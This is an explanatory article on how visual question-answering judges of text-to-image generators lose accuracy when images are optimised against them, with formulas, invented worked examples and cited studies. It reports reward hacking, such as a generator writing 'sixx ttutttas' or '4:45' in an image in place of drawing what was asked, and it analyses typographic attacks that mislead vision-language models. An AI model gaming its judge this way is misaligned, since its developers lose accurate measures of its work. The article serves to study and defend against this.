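# How visual question-answering judges lose accuracy on images optimised to satisfy them

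## How a question-answering model judges an image, and how its accuracy is measured

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The picture often differs from the prompt. It may leave out an object, show the wrong number of objects, or give a colour to the wrong one. Checking by eye is slow and expensive, so researchers use vision-language models for much of this work. The model decides whether an image matches its prompt by answering questions about the image. This task is called visual question answering (VQA), and a model used this way is a VQA judge.

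Researchers first used such judges to compare generators. Developers now also use them to improve generators, either by selecting the image the judge scores highest from several candidates or by training the generator to score higher. Both methods favour images the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, so accuracy measured on ordinary images may not hold for images produced this way. Checking whether it does requires knowing how the judge computes its score and which kind of error the accuracy figure counts.

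### From prompt to score

A language model or a fixed template splits the prompt "three red apples left of a bowl" into atomic questions, each about a single fact: Are there apples? Is there a bowl? Are the apples red? Are there three of them? Are they left of the bowl? The judge receives the image with each question in turn, and a formula combines the answers.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, set the pattern. They prompted GPT-3 to list the elements of a prompt and to write two questions for each, one with "yes" as the right answer ("are there three dogs?") and one with the element itself as the answer ("how many dogs are there?", with choices from 1 to 4). A text-only model then answered the questions from the prompt, and Hu and colleagues dropped those on which it disagreed with GPT-3. The score is the share of the N remaining questions that the judge answers as expected:

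TIFA = (answers that match the expected answer) / N

Suppose the generator draws four red apples to the left of a bowl, and the judge answers every question correctly. The image scores 4/5, or 0.8, on the five questions above, but a person asked whether it matches the prompt would say no.

Answers to independent questions can also contradict each other. A judge may say that there is no motorcycle in the image and then say that the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (DSG; Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by arranging the questions in a graph. "Are the apples red?" depends on "are there apples?", and if the answer to the first question is "no", the method skips all the questions that depend on it and gives no credit for them. An image of an empty bowl therefore earns one point out of five, whatever the judge would have answered about the colour of the absent apples. DSG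 also improved the questions themselves. On 30 prompts, experts found 96.5% of its questions to be atomic, against 78.5% of TIFA's.

It is less clear whether the graph improves the final score. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024) applied both scoring rules to the same DSG questions. The dependency rule clearly helped Fuyu, the weakest VQA model in the comparison, but TIFA's plain average improved results for more of the models on a test of how well scores separate images with different errors.

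Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, gave up splitting the prompt. Their VQAScore puts one question to the judge and reads off the probability it assigns to the word "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

The VQAScore paper argued against decomposition because language models write bad questions for complicated prompts. Given "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?". On Winoground, a benchmark that tests whether a model can match two similar captions to two images, VQAScore with the LLaVA-1.5 model got 29.8% of cases entirely right. TIFA and DSG got 15.5% with the same model, slightly below chance.

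Soft-TIFA combines the two ideas. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, generated their prompts from templates, so the same templates could supply one well-formed question for every object, attribute, count and relation. For each question the method records the probability pᵢ that the judge gives to the right answer, and then takes a mean:

Arithmetic: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric: (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

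If the judge gives the picture with four apples 0.99 for apples, 0.98 for the bowl, 0.97 for red, 0.05 for "three" and 0.91 for the position, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.53. One failed element lowers the geometric mean more, which suits a strict reading in which an image is wrong if any part of it is wrong.

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the geometric version reached 94.5%, the arithmetic version 93.0%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. *VisExMEM* (2026), which scores images on separate visual claims, found by contrast that the arithmetic mean of its own claim predictions did best on all five benchmarks, followed by the geometric mean. Differences in the human labels probably explain much of this disagreement. Kamath and colleagues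 marked a prompt as failed if any element failed, whereas several of the *VisExMEM* benchmarks use graded ratings, which give almost full marks to an image with a small error.

A detector-based judge checks images with an object detector instead of a language model that answers questions. *GenEval* (2023), the standard example, has 553 short prompts on objects, colours, counts from two to four, and positions. Its detector, trained on photographs, draws a box around each object it recognises, and GenEval counts the boxes and calculates positions from their coordinates. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, is used to classify each object's colour after the background is masked out. This method has different causes of error from question answering. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table tends to fail because the two boxes overlap too much, and the detector performs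 poorly on art that does not resemble photographs. GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of images when it was published, but now agree less with human judgement on images from newer generators.

### Four ways to optimise against a score

The lightest use of a VQA judge is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The generator makes N images for one prompt, the judge ranks them, and the user keeps the top one. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) ranked three to nine candidates from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion by VQAScore. This was two to three times as effective at raising human ratings as ranking by PickScore or ImageReward, two scorers trained on human preferences. Selection by a VQA judge can therefore give people better images, at least when N is small.

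Fine-tuning on selected images changes the generator itself, so the effect of the selection lasts. The developer generates many images, keeps those the judge scores highly, and trains the generator to reproduce them, often over several rounds. *DreamSync* (2023) used the VQA model BLIP-2 as its training judge, the judge whose score the generator is optimised to raise. For part of its evaluation, it used a different model, PaLI, to address the concern that the result merely reflected BLIP-2's biases. PaLI was a held-out judge, one that plays no part in training or selection.

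In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images, the judge scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method needs only a score from the judge. Hu and colleagues already thought this was feasible with TIFA in 2023, because judging an image took much less time than generating one with a diffusion model.

Backpropagation through the judge also uses the judge's internals. VQAScore and Soft-TIFA are probabilities that change smoothly with the pixels, so a developer who has the judge's weights can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score and pass that signal back to the generator. TIFA can't be used this way because it counts correct answers, so its score changes in jumps. *ReNO* (2024) optimises the starting noise of one-step generators against a reward and leaves their weights unchanged. The other methods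 change the generator's weights, which turns an untuned generator into a tuned one.

Developers often restrain this kind of training with a KL penalty, a term that charges the generator for moving away from its untuned output distribution. The training objective becomes

average score − β × KL(tuned ‖ untuned)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_tuned(x) / p_untuned(x)) over images x drawn from the tuned generator. It is zero when the two distributions coincide. It grows when the tuned generator favours images that the untuned one would rarely have produced. A large β keeps the generator near its starting point and a small β lets it travel. The penalty measures distance only; whether the judge was right about an image does not enter into it.

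### Counting a judge's errors

To check a judge, people label the same images without seeing its verdicts. If the judge returns a probability, someone must first set a threshold above which an image counts as accepted. Each image then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the judge accepted it and whether people did.

| | People call it correct | People call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
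| Judge accepts | a (true pass) | b (false pass) |
| Judge rejects | c (false fail) | d (true fail) |

With n = a + b + c + d, the usual measures are:

- Overall agreement: (a + d) / n.
- False-pass rate, the share of wrong images that the judge accepts: b / (b + d).
- False-fail rate, the share of correct images that the judge rejects: c / (a + c).
- Precision of a pass, the share of accepted images that people also call correct: a / (a + b).
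- Cohen's kappa: (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept to their own rate of acceptance but assigned verdicts at random, which is ((a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)) / n². Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

These measures can move in opposite directions. The following invented cases each contain 100 images.

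| Case | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted | Agreement | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Precision of a pass | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85% | 20% | 10% | 82% | 0.70 |
| Better images, same error rates | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89% | 20% | 10% | 98% | 0.53 |
| Better images, weaker judge | 83 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 85% | 80% | 8% | 91% | 0.13 |
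| Harder prompts, same error rates | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 81% | 20% | 10% | 33% | 0.40 |

The share of wrong images that the judge catches falls from four in five to one in five. A developer who tracked only agreement would miss this, because agreement is 85% both on ordinary images and with the weaker judge. Precision of a pass would even rise, from 82% to 91%. Neither measure shows the decline because the generator has improved, so few wrong images remain for the judge to miss.

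Kappa drops in that case too, but a drop in kappa does not always mean the judge has got worse. Kappa depends on how many of the images are correct, so it also falls from 0.70 to 0.53 when the images improve and the judge's error rates stay the same. Precision depends on this too, and on the harder prompts two passes in three are false, with no change in either error rate. The false-pass rate is therefore the figure to compare before and after optimisation to find out whether the judge has got worse at spotting wrong images. Precision is the figure that matters to someone about to rely on an accepted image. The false-pass rate is hard to measure for a good generator because few of its images are wrong. For the weaker judge it rests on only ten wrong images, so a study would have to label many more images to estimate it reliably.

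Human labels are also noisy. When Hu and colleagues asked annotators to rate how well an image matched its text on a scale from 1 to 5, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67. It was 0.88 when annotators answered TIFA's individual questions, so atomic questions seem to help people as well as models.

### Why a correlation with human ratings says little here

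The papers that introduced these judges mostly reported agreement with human judgements rather than error rates. Hu and colleagues collected human ratings for 800 images, made from 160 prompts by five generators ranging from minDALL-E to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared these ratings with the judges' scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. TIFA reached 0.60, while CLIPScore, an older similarity measure based on CLIP, reached 0.33. Lin and colleagues reported that VQAScore put pairs of images from the same 160 prompts in the human order 71.2% of the time, against 54.1% for CLIPScore. These results explain why the field adopted VQA judges, but the generators and judges tested are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Among recent evaluators, *DynEval* (2026) claims a higher overall correlation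 with human judgements than existing evaluators across 11 benchmarks.

A newer, higher correlation would not establish the judge's accuracy on optimised images either. Rank correlation measures how well a judge orders images across a wide range of quality, and much of that ordering is easy. Optimised images nearly all score close to the top, so the judge's accuracy on them depends on whether they deserve those scores. Rare mistakes also have little effect on the correlation. If 4 of the 800 images contained a written "3" that the judge took for three objects, the correlation would barely change. This is a simple typographic attack, in which text in an image makes a model report what the text says instead of what is depicted. A generator rewarded for such images could make them its usual output.

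A metric that ranks images well can still give scores that are too high or too low. The geometric version of Soft-TIFA has the highest AUROC in the comparison by Kamath and colleagues, yet its average score exceeds the human pass rate for all eight generators they tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, its average score is 44.6, while people passed 31.0% of the images.

The same study gives direct evidence that a judge's agreement with people depends on both the judge and the images. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore on three successive versions of the Qwen vision-language model. Each version agreed well with people on images from generators released before it, and progressively less well on images from generators released after it. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, though Kamath and colleagues warn that it might drift in the same way over a longer period. These generators were newer than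 the judge, which is a milder change than training a generator on the judge's own score.

Hu and colleagues also checked individual answers. Their best judge, mPLUG, agreed with people on 84.5% of 1,029 questions. When the judge's answer differed from the expected one, they attributed fewer than a quarter of the cases to an error by the judge. Because that analysis covers only failed questions, it can find only cases where the judge wrongly failed an image. It leaves out answers that matched the expected one although the image was wrong, which are the errors that can raise a generator's score.

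### The tendency to answer "yes"

Question-based metrics are known to lean towards acceptance, partly because of the questions themselves. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, generated questions for TIFA, DSG and a related metric called VPEval from captions of everyday photographs. For all three metrics, "yes" was the expected answer to at least 99% of the yes/no questions. In the multiple-choice questions used by TIFA and VPEval, the first option was correct about 94% of the time. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore score very well on the yes/no questions without using the images. A language model that never saw the images scored only slightly below the VQA models.

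VQA models answer "yes" at very high base rates, according to earlier work that Ross and colleagues relied on without measuring the bias themselves. Lin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of DSG's Winoground questions whose correct answer was "no". In the terms of the two-by-two table, this is the false-pass rate for single questions. Winoground is deliberately hard and LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for current judges.

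When Ross and colleagues paired each prompt with a random picture, every metric dropped sharply, which shows that the judges do use the image. But an unrelated picture is easy to reject, and the errors that matter in tuning are smaller, such as a fourth apple when the prompt asked for three.

The two biases compound each other. If every expected answer is "yes", a judge that says "yes" too readily never loses a point for it, and every wrong "yes" is a false pass. Ross and colleagues suggest adding questions whose correct answer is "no", which would expose this bias. Lin and colleagues prefer to use the probability of "yes" instead of the bare answer. That helps with ranking, because a uniform bias raises all scores without changing their order, but it does not help when a fixed threshold decides which images pass.

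Adding a second judge protects against only some scoring errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports Soft-TIFA scores from both Qwen3-VL-8B and an independent model, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same atomic questions. Errors specific to the Qwen model should appear as a gap between the two scores, but neither model would check anything the questions omit.

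## Why optimisation changes a judge's error rates

A judge's false-pass rate is an average over the wrong images it receives. Optimisation changes which images those are, so the rate can rise even though the judge's verdict on any given image stays the same. For a judge that only passes or fails images, a short calculation gives the size of the rise.

### A pass/fail reward with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the untuned generator draws image x, and let r(x) be 1 if the training judge accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises the KL-penalised objective, which in this notation is

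(average of r under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

To find it, define a second distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Expressing p₀ through p* and substituting it into the KL term turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, proves this for any bounded reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) applies the pass/fail version to text-to-image training.

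At the optimum, the probability of every accepted image, whether a true or a false pass, has grown by a factor of w = e^(1/β) relative to that of every rejected image. For example, w is 6 when β is 0.56 and 148 when β is 0.2.

In the two-by-two table of judge against people, training therefore multiplies a and b by w and leaves c and d alone (before everything is rescaled to add up to 100%). The precision of a pass does not move:

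wa / (wa + wb) = a / (a + b)

The false-pass rate does. If it was f for the untuned generator, it becomes

wb / (wb + d) = wf / (wf + 1 − f)

Training makes the wrong images that the judge catches rarer, so a growing share of the remaining wrong images are ones it misses. Training also makes correct images that the judge fails rarer, which lowers its false-fail rate.

### A worked example, and why hard prompts suffer most

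Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones. The table shows its results on two sets of prompts. The untuned generator gets 40% of its images right on the first set and 10% on the second. These figures are invented, though w = 6 is close to the average change in the odds of a correct image that Bhatnagar measured after training on a detector-based reward. That change varied widely between prompts.

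| Untuned images correct | w | Judge accepts | People call correct | Agreement | False-pass rate | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 (untuned) | 47% | 40% | 89% | 15% | 81% |
| 40% | 6 | 84% | 69% | 83% | 51% | 81% |
| 40% | no limit | 100% | 81% | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| 10% | 1 (untuned) | 23% | 10% | 86% | 15% | 41% |
| 10% | 6 | 64% | 27% | 62% | 51% | 41% |
| 10% | no limit | 100% | 41% | 41% | 100% | 41% |

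The false-pass rate rises from 15% to 51% on both prompt sets, but agreement falls by 6 points on the easier prompts and by 24 on the harder ones. Before tuning, nine in ten images for the hard prompts were wrong, so even a 15% false-pass rate produced more false passes than true ones, and training then increased both.

The judge's score also becomes a worse guide to progress. On the hard prompts, the acceptance rate rises by 41 points, but the share of correct images rises by only 17. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term for cases where performance on the true objective gets worse. By that definition, the table shows no reward hacking because the generator improved, although the judge accepts half of the wrong images after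 tuning.

Agreement does not have to fall after tuning. It is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the share of passed images that people call right and the share of rejected images that people call wrong. A larger w gives the first share more weight. If the untuned generator gets 80% of its images right, the two shares are 96% and 81%, so agreement rises from 93% to 96% at w = 6, even though the false-pass rate rises to 51%.

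A developer is also likely to optimise more strongly on harder prompts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the same β leads to very different acceptance rates depending on where the generator starts, and suggests fixing a target acceptance rate instead of β. In the example, a target of 90% requires w = 10 on the easier prompts and w = 30 on the harder ones, which gives false-pass rates of 64% and 84% respectively.

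### Selection with the same judge

Selecting images with a pass/fail judge has a similar effect without any training. If the system draws images until the judge accepts one, the result is a random accepted image, which is the "no limit" row of the table. Accuracy then can't exceed the judge's precision, the share of accepted images that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the same is true of programs checked by unit tests, because resampling can't lower the probability that an accepted program is wrong, however much computing power it uses. When they penalised wrong accepted programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

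Best-of-N with a pass/fail judge lies between the untuned row and that ceiling. Drawing four images and keeping an accepted one, if any, corresponds to w ≈ 6 on the example's hard prompts and w ≈ 13 on the easier ones.

Human checks of mathematical answers show how much the difficulty of a task matters. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the wrong share of accepted answers as

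(1 − α) × ε / (α + (1 − α) × ε)

where α is the share of correct answers and ε is the false-pass rate. The formula assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. They grouped problems by how many attempts a language model needed to get an accepted answer, then had people mark a random sample of the accepted ones. People found 28% of them wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. A language model marking the same answers found only 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4% wrong, so using a second automatic judge would have hidden about half of the problem. The tasks are not images, but the formula depends only on the two rates.

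Tuning also lowers precision over a whole prompt set, even when precision on each prompt stays fixed, because hard prompts, where precision is lower, make up a growing share of the accepted images. Most accepted images come from easy prompts before tuning, but tuning raises acceptance most where it was low. If the two sets in the example are the same size, their joint precision falls from 68% to 64% at w = 6, and approaches 61% as w grows.

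Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, describe this effect for VQA judges and call it prompt reweighting. They distinguish it from within-prompt selection, where the search changes which image a given prompt receives. In one experiment, they drew up to N images from FLUX.1-dev for each GenEval 2 prompt and released the first whose score from the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed a set threshold. If none passed, they released nothing. A held-out judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then scored the released images. The images' average loss, defined as one minus the geometric Soft-TIFA score, rose from 0.234 to 0.310 as N increased from 4 to 16.

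Because this rule takes the first accepted image rather than the highest-scoring one, selection among images of the same prompt can hardly explain the rise. Prompt reweighting can, because extra attempts let harder prompts through. Part of the effect comes from the threshold, which Yin and colleagues had set by treating all images of a prompt as independent observations. When the threshold was set using one image per prompt, the loss at N = 16 was only 0.196. People who checked images released under the looser threshold found at least one failed requirement in 38% of them. A stricter threshold, calibrated on the released images themselves, lowered the overall loss to 0.162, but the hardest prompts, those with nine or ten requirements, still had a loss of 0.398, and only 5% of them received an image.

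### Graded scores reach the images the judge overrates most

A pass/fail judge gives all accepted images the same result. VQAScore and Soft-TIFA give graded scores, so selecting the highest-scoring image also means choosing among the images that would pass. This helps as long as correct images score higher than false passes, but does harm if the very highest scores go to incorrect images.

Another invented example shows how the balance can change with N. Suppose that 40% of a generator's images are correct and score 0.90, while 59.5% are wrong and score 0.20. The remaining 0.5% contain some feature that the judge overrates, so they score 0.99 although they are wrong. The image kept by best-of-N is correct when the N candidates include at least one correct image and no overrated one:

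P(correct) = 0.995^N − 0.595^N

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept image is correct | 40% | 85% | 92% | 73% | 28% |

If the same judge only passed or failed images at a threshold of 0.5, the kept image would be correct almost 99% of the time at N = 256, because false passes are rare and a pass/fail judge would not rank them above correct images. The benefit people saw when VQAScore ranked three to nine candidates is therefore compatible with harm at much larger N.

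Training on a graded score s has the same weakness when the KL penalty's weight β is small. The optimal distribution is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(s(x)/β), so training multiplies the probability of an image that scores 0.99, relative to one that scores 0.90, by e^(0.09/β). This factor is about 1.2 at β = 0.56, 6 at β = 0.05, and 8,000 at β = 0.01.

GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, can enlarge small differences further because it normalises each image's score within a group of images generated for the same prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that when all images in a group score nearly the same, the generator can overfit to negligible differences magnified by normalisation. Tuned images tend to have nearly the same scores because most are already close to the top.

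### A generator that learns can change what the judge sees

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each image separately. A real generator uses the same weights for all images, so an update that makes one image more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The generator may also be unable to represent p*.

Dymetman illustrates the consequence with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot learn the rule directly. At 1/β = 5 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at 1/β = 10 it put 97% on a single sequence. The model concentrated on the accepted sequences it could produce most reliably and rarely produced the rest.

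This is a toy language model, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. But the collapse removes the reason to expect precision to stay fixed. If a generator can write a "3" more reliably than it can draw three apples, and the judge accepts both, training may settle on the written number. With no KL penalty, a generator that produced only false passes would reach the maximum score of 1, the same as one that drew every prompt correctly.

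The survey adds that the reward model stays the same while the generator keeps changing, which gives the generator time to learn artefacts of the scoring. Errors that were too rare to show up when people checked the judge can then become common, or new ones can appear. In both cases precision falls, and the earlier measurement of the judge does not reflect the drop.

Training can also raise agreement, because the generator may learn to place objects correctly or draw the right number of them, rather than only repeating its existing successes more often. Suppose training raises the share of correct images in the first example from 40% to 90%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, agreement rises from 89% to 94%.

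### Which observation separates the cases

Comparing human labels on images from the same prompts before and after optimisation can distinguish these explanations, if the comparison is made prompt by prompt. Uniform reweighting leaves the mix of accepted images for each prompt unchanged. If written numbers made up 1% of a prompt's accepted images before optimisation, they should make up about 1% afterwards, while the false-pass rate follows the formula above. A fall in precision across the whole set does not rule out uniform reweighting, because hard prompts may account for a larger share of the accepted images after optimisation.

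If precision falls within prompts, the next step is to examine the untuned generator's highest-scoring images. If a graded score is the cause, people will find more mistakes among the top scores than among slightly lower ones, and best-of-N will select the same mistakes from the untuned generator as N grows. An error that is frequent after training but absent from these images suggests that the generator learned it during training. It could still have been a rare exploit that training made common, because finding none in 3,000 untuned images shows only that its rate was probably below 0.1%.

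Reweighting images by a pass/fail judge's verdicts can't raise the share of correct images for a prompt above the judge's precision before tuning, which is the share of passed images that were correct. That precision was 81% in the first example and 41% in the second. If people call 60% of the tuned images correct on a prompt where the precision was 41%, the generator has learned something useful that could not have come from selecting among its earlier images by the judge's verdicts alone.

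## Written text accepted in place of what was asked for

A generator trained to draw a given number of animals can learn to write the number instead. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) documents this in an appendix, where one picture shows eight turtles beneath the lettering "sixx ttutttas". Two years later, a search for an image of a clock showing 4:45 produced one with "4:45" written on its face, and a newer judge accepted it.

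### A counting reward that lettering could raise

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that makes an image by removing random noise over a series of steps (50 in this case). Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely.

The score for matching the prompt came from two models. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered a question about the image with a short description. BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, then compared the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues used its recall version, which finds the closest match in the description for each word or word fragment of the prompt and averages the similarities:

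reward = average over prompt words of (similarity to the closest word in the description)

In the counting run, DDPO maximised the average reward on prompts of the form "n animals", with no KL penalty. "Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" gives "what is happening in this image?" as an example question, but does not state which question LLaVA received in that run. LLaVA was therefore a looser VQA judge than one that answers "are there six turtles?" with yes or no.

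Black and colleagues describe the result as a typographic attack in which LLaVA mistook the number in the lettering for the number of animals. But the formula would reward lettering even if LLaVA made no mistake, because recall falls when prompt words are missing from the description but is unaffected by extra words. An accurate description such as "turtles under a sign that says six turtles" would still score very well against the prompt "six turtles".

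The evidence for this consists of examples. Black and colleagues do not report how many tuned images contained lettering, how many showed the right number of animals, or how these numbers changed during training. Their one quantitative study of over-optimisation used a different reward, ImageReward, and evaluated the images with a predictor of aesthetic quality, which does not check whether the number of animals is correct.

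The same method worked as intended on other prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", where the images came to match the text much better. The untuned generator had never succeeded on that prompt, so Black and colleagues concluded that the improvement must have carried over from others. Writing the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals could spread between prompts in the same way, because it satisfies the judge for every animal and every n.

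To limit over-optimisation, the researchers inspected the images by eye and chose the last saved version of each generator before its images began to deteriorate. This catches obvious damage, such as the pure noise that appeared when they rewarded images for being hard to compress. A wrong count, as in the image of eight recognisable turtles under a caption, is harder to catch because someone has to count the turtles.

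### The time as text on a clock face

Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, though they did not train a generator on the judge. Their method searches for high-scoring images during generation. A flow map, a network that predicts the finished image from a noisy intermediate one, lets the judge score the likely result early. The gradient of that score, which shows how to change the image to raise it, steers the remaining steps. The search also drops low-scoring candidates and copies high-scoring ones.

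The judge was Skywork-VL Reward, and the reward compared its scores for the two possible answers:

reward = sigmoid(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The prompt was "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", and the question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search put the text "4:45" on the clock face instead of setting the hands to that time, and the judge gave the image a high score. Sabour and colleagues give only a single example here too, but it shows that the exploit does not require changing the generator's weights.

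The clock example does not show that best-of-N selection would find the same exploit. Best-of-N selects from images that the generator drew unaided, so a clock with the time written in digits would have to appear by chance. A set of 256 candidates would include at least one such image 23% of the time if one image in 1,000 had this feature, and 92% of the time if one in 100 did. Gradients can push an image towards features that the generator would almost never produce, which Sabour and colleagues count among the strengths of their method. They do not report how often the generator writes the time in digits on a clock when no judge is involved.

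### Why a written answer can pass

A VQA judge reads text through the same vision encoder it uses to recognise objects. The encoder divides the image into small squares and converts each one into a vector, and the language model receives these vectors together with the question. Part of a turtle and part of the word "six" therefore arrive in the same form. Counting the turtles means combining many squares and telling neighbouring animals apart, while reading the word takes only a few squares. Labels in ordinary photographs usually describe what they are attached to, so a model that relies on them seldom makes a mistake.

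The question often doesn't specify whether written text or depicted content should count. For example, "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" does not mention the hands. Sabour and colleagues distinguish images that fool the judge from images that satisfy the literal question but miss its intent. A more precise question should help if the judge accepted a loose reading, but may not if the judge can't distinguish written from depicted content.

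The weakness also appears in models that answer no questions, such as CLIP. *StepX-OPD* (2026), a paper on combining several rewards in one image generator, cites earlier work in which generators guided by CLIP wrote the single word they were given into the image. Misspelled text also seems to work, since "sixx ttutttas" raised the reward, and a filter for the exact word "six" would miss it.

### How far written words mislead vision-language models

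*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a written word changes a model's answer when the rest of the picture stays the same. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words. A second version of each picture covers the note in its own colour to hide the word, and a third adds the same word back in a printed font.

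In the test, a model answers "What entity is depicted in the image?" by choosing between the object and the written word, listed in random order. The table gives the share of correct answers for the twelve models that can answer questions.

| Model | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98% | 40% | 44% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 98% | 58% | 61% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 99% | 58% | 55% |
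| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97% | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 52% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 82% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 99% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99% | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 85% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The four LLaVA models are the most informative because they share one vision encoder but use different language models. When the encoder was used alone as a classifier, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34% when the handwritten word was visible. With the 34B language model, accuracy reached 85%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to identify most of the objects, and the larger language model made better use of it. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models read text in images better, so their resistance to being misled by the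 words does not come from overlooking them.

Model size does not reliably predict resistance to the attack, though. LLaVA 13B did no better than LLaVA 7B, Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version on handwritten words, and the 90B Llama model did worse than LLaVA 34B. In a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the attack better on its own brought no clear gain and lowered overall performance.

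Training data also matters, at least for encoders. Ten CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets ranged in accuracy from 68% to 92% on the handwritten words. Across 99 models of this general type, accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. A generator under optimisation can drift towards whatever size, placement and wording the judge scores highest, whereas the photographers did not choose the size of their notes to defeat a particular model.

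For this reason, optimisation could cause a larger drop than the roughly 3 points measured for GPT-4o. The objects in SCAM are also easy to recognise, and every model scores above 97% when the word is hidden. Counting eight turtles or reading the hands of a clock is harder, so written answers probably mislead models more often on those tasks. The models are also dated (Claude Sonnet 4 is from May 2025), and the comparison includes no Qwen model, although Kamath and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both used Qwen models as judges.

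SCAM tests models with a question about what is *depicted*, and a note with "taxi" written on it does not depict a taxi. Many models named the written word anyway, so literal readings of a loose question can't be the whole explanation.

### What the two remedies for the clock achieved

Sabour and colleagues tried two ways of closing the loophole. The first was a longer, more explicit question that ruled out known cheats. They found that this works when there are only a few. With four or more conditions, the question became brittle. The reward was hard to interpret, and the search settled on wrong images that small changes could not improve.

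The second remedy was to replace the question with several simpler ones and add up the scores. For the clock, Sabour and colleagues asked whether the hour hand lay between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12. This requires more calls to the judge, but they describe it as more robust in practice, and they used it to produce the correct clock that opens their paper. They do not report a failure rate for either remedy, how many clocks they generated under each question, or how many of those clocks people would call correct.

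The second remedy also made two changes at once, splitting the question into three and naming the parts of the clock that had to show the answer. None of the three questions contains "4:45", so the text on the face no longer answers any of them directly. A single question about both hands would show how much each change contributed to the improvement, but Sabour and colleagues do not report that comparison.

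The difference matters for counting prompts. TIFA and similar methods already split "six turtles" into "are there turtles?" and "are there six turtles?", but a written "six" can still satisfy the second question. A question can ask about a clock's hands, but a count has no similar feature to ask about. A question could tell the judge to ignore writing and count only the animals, but this is the first remedy again, and SCAM suggests that some judges would still follow the text.

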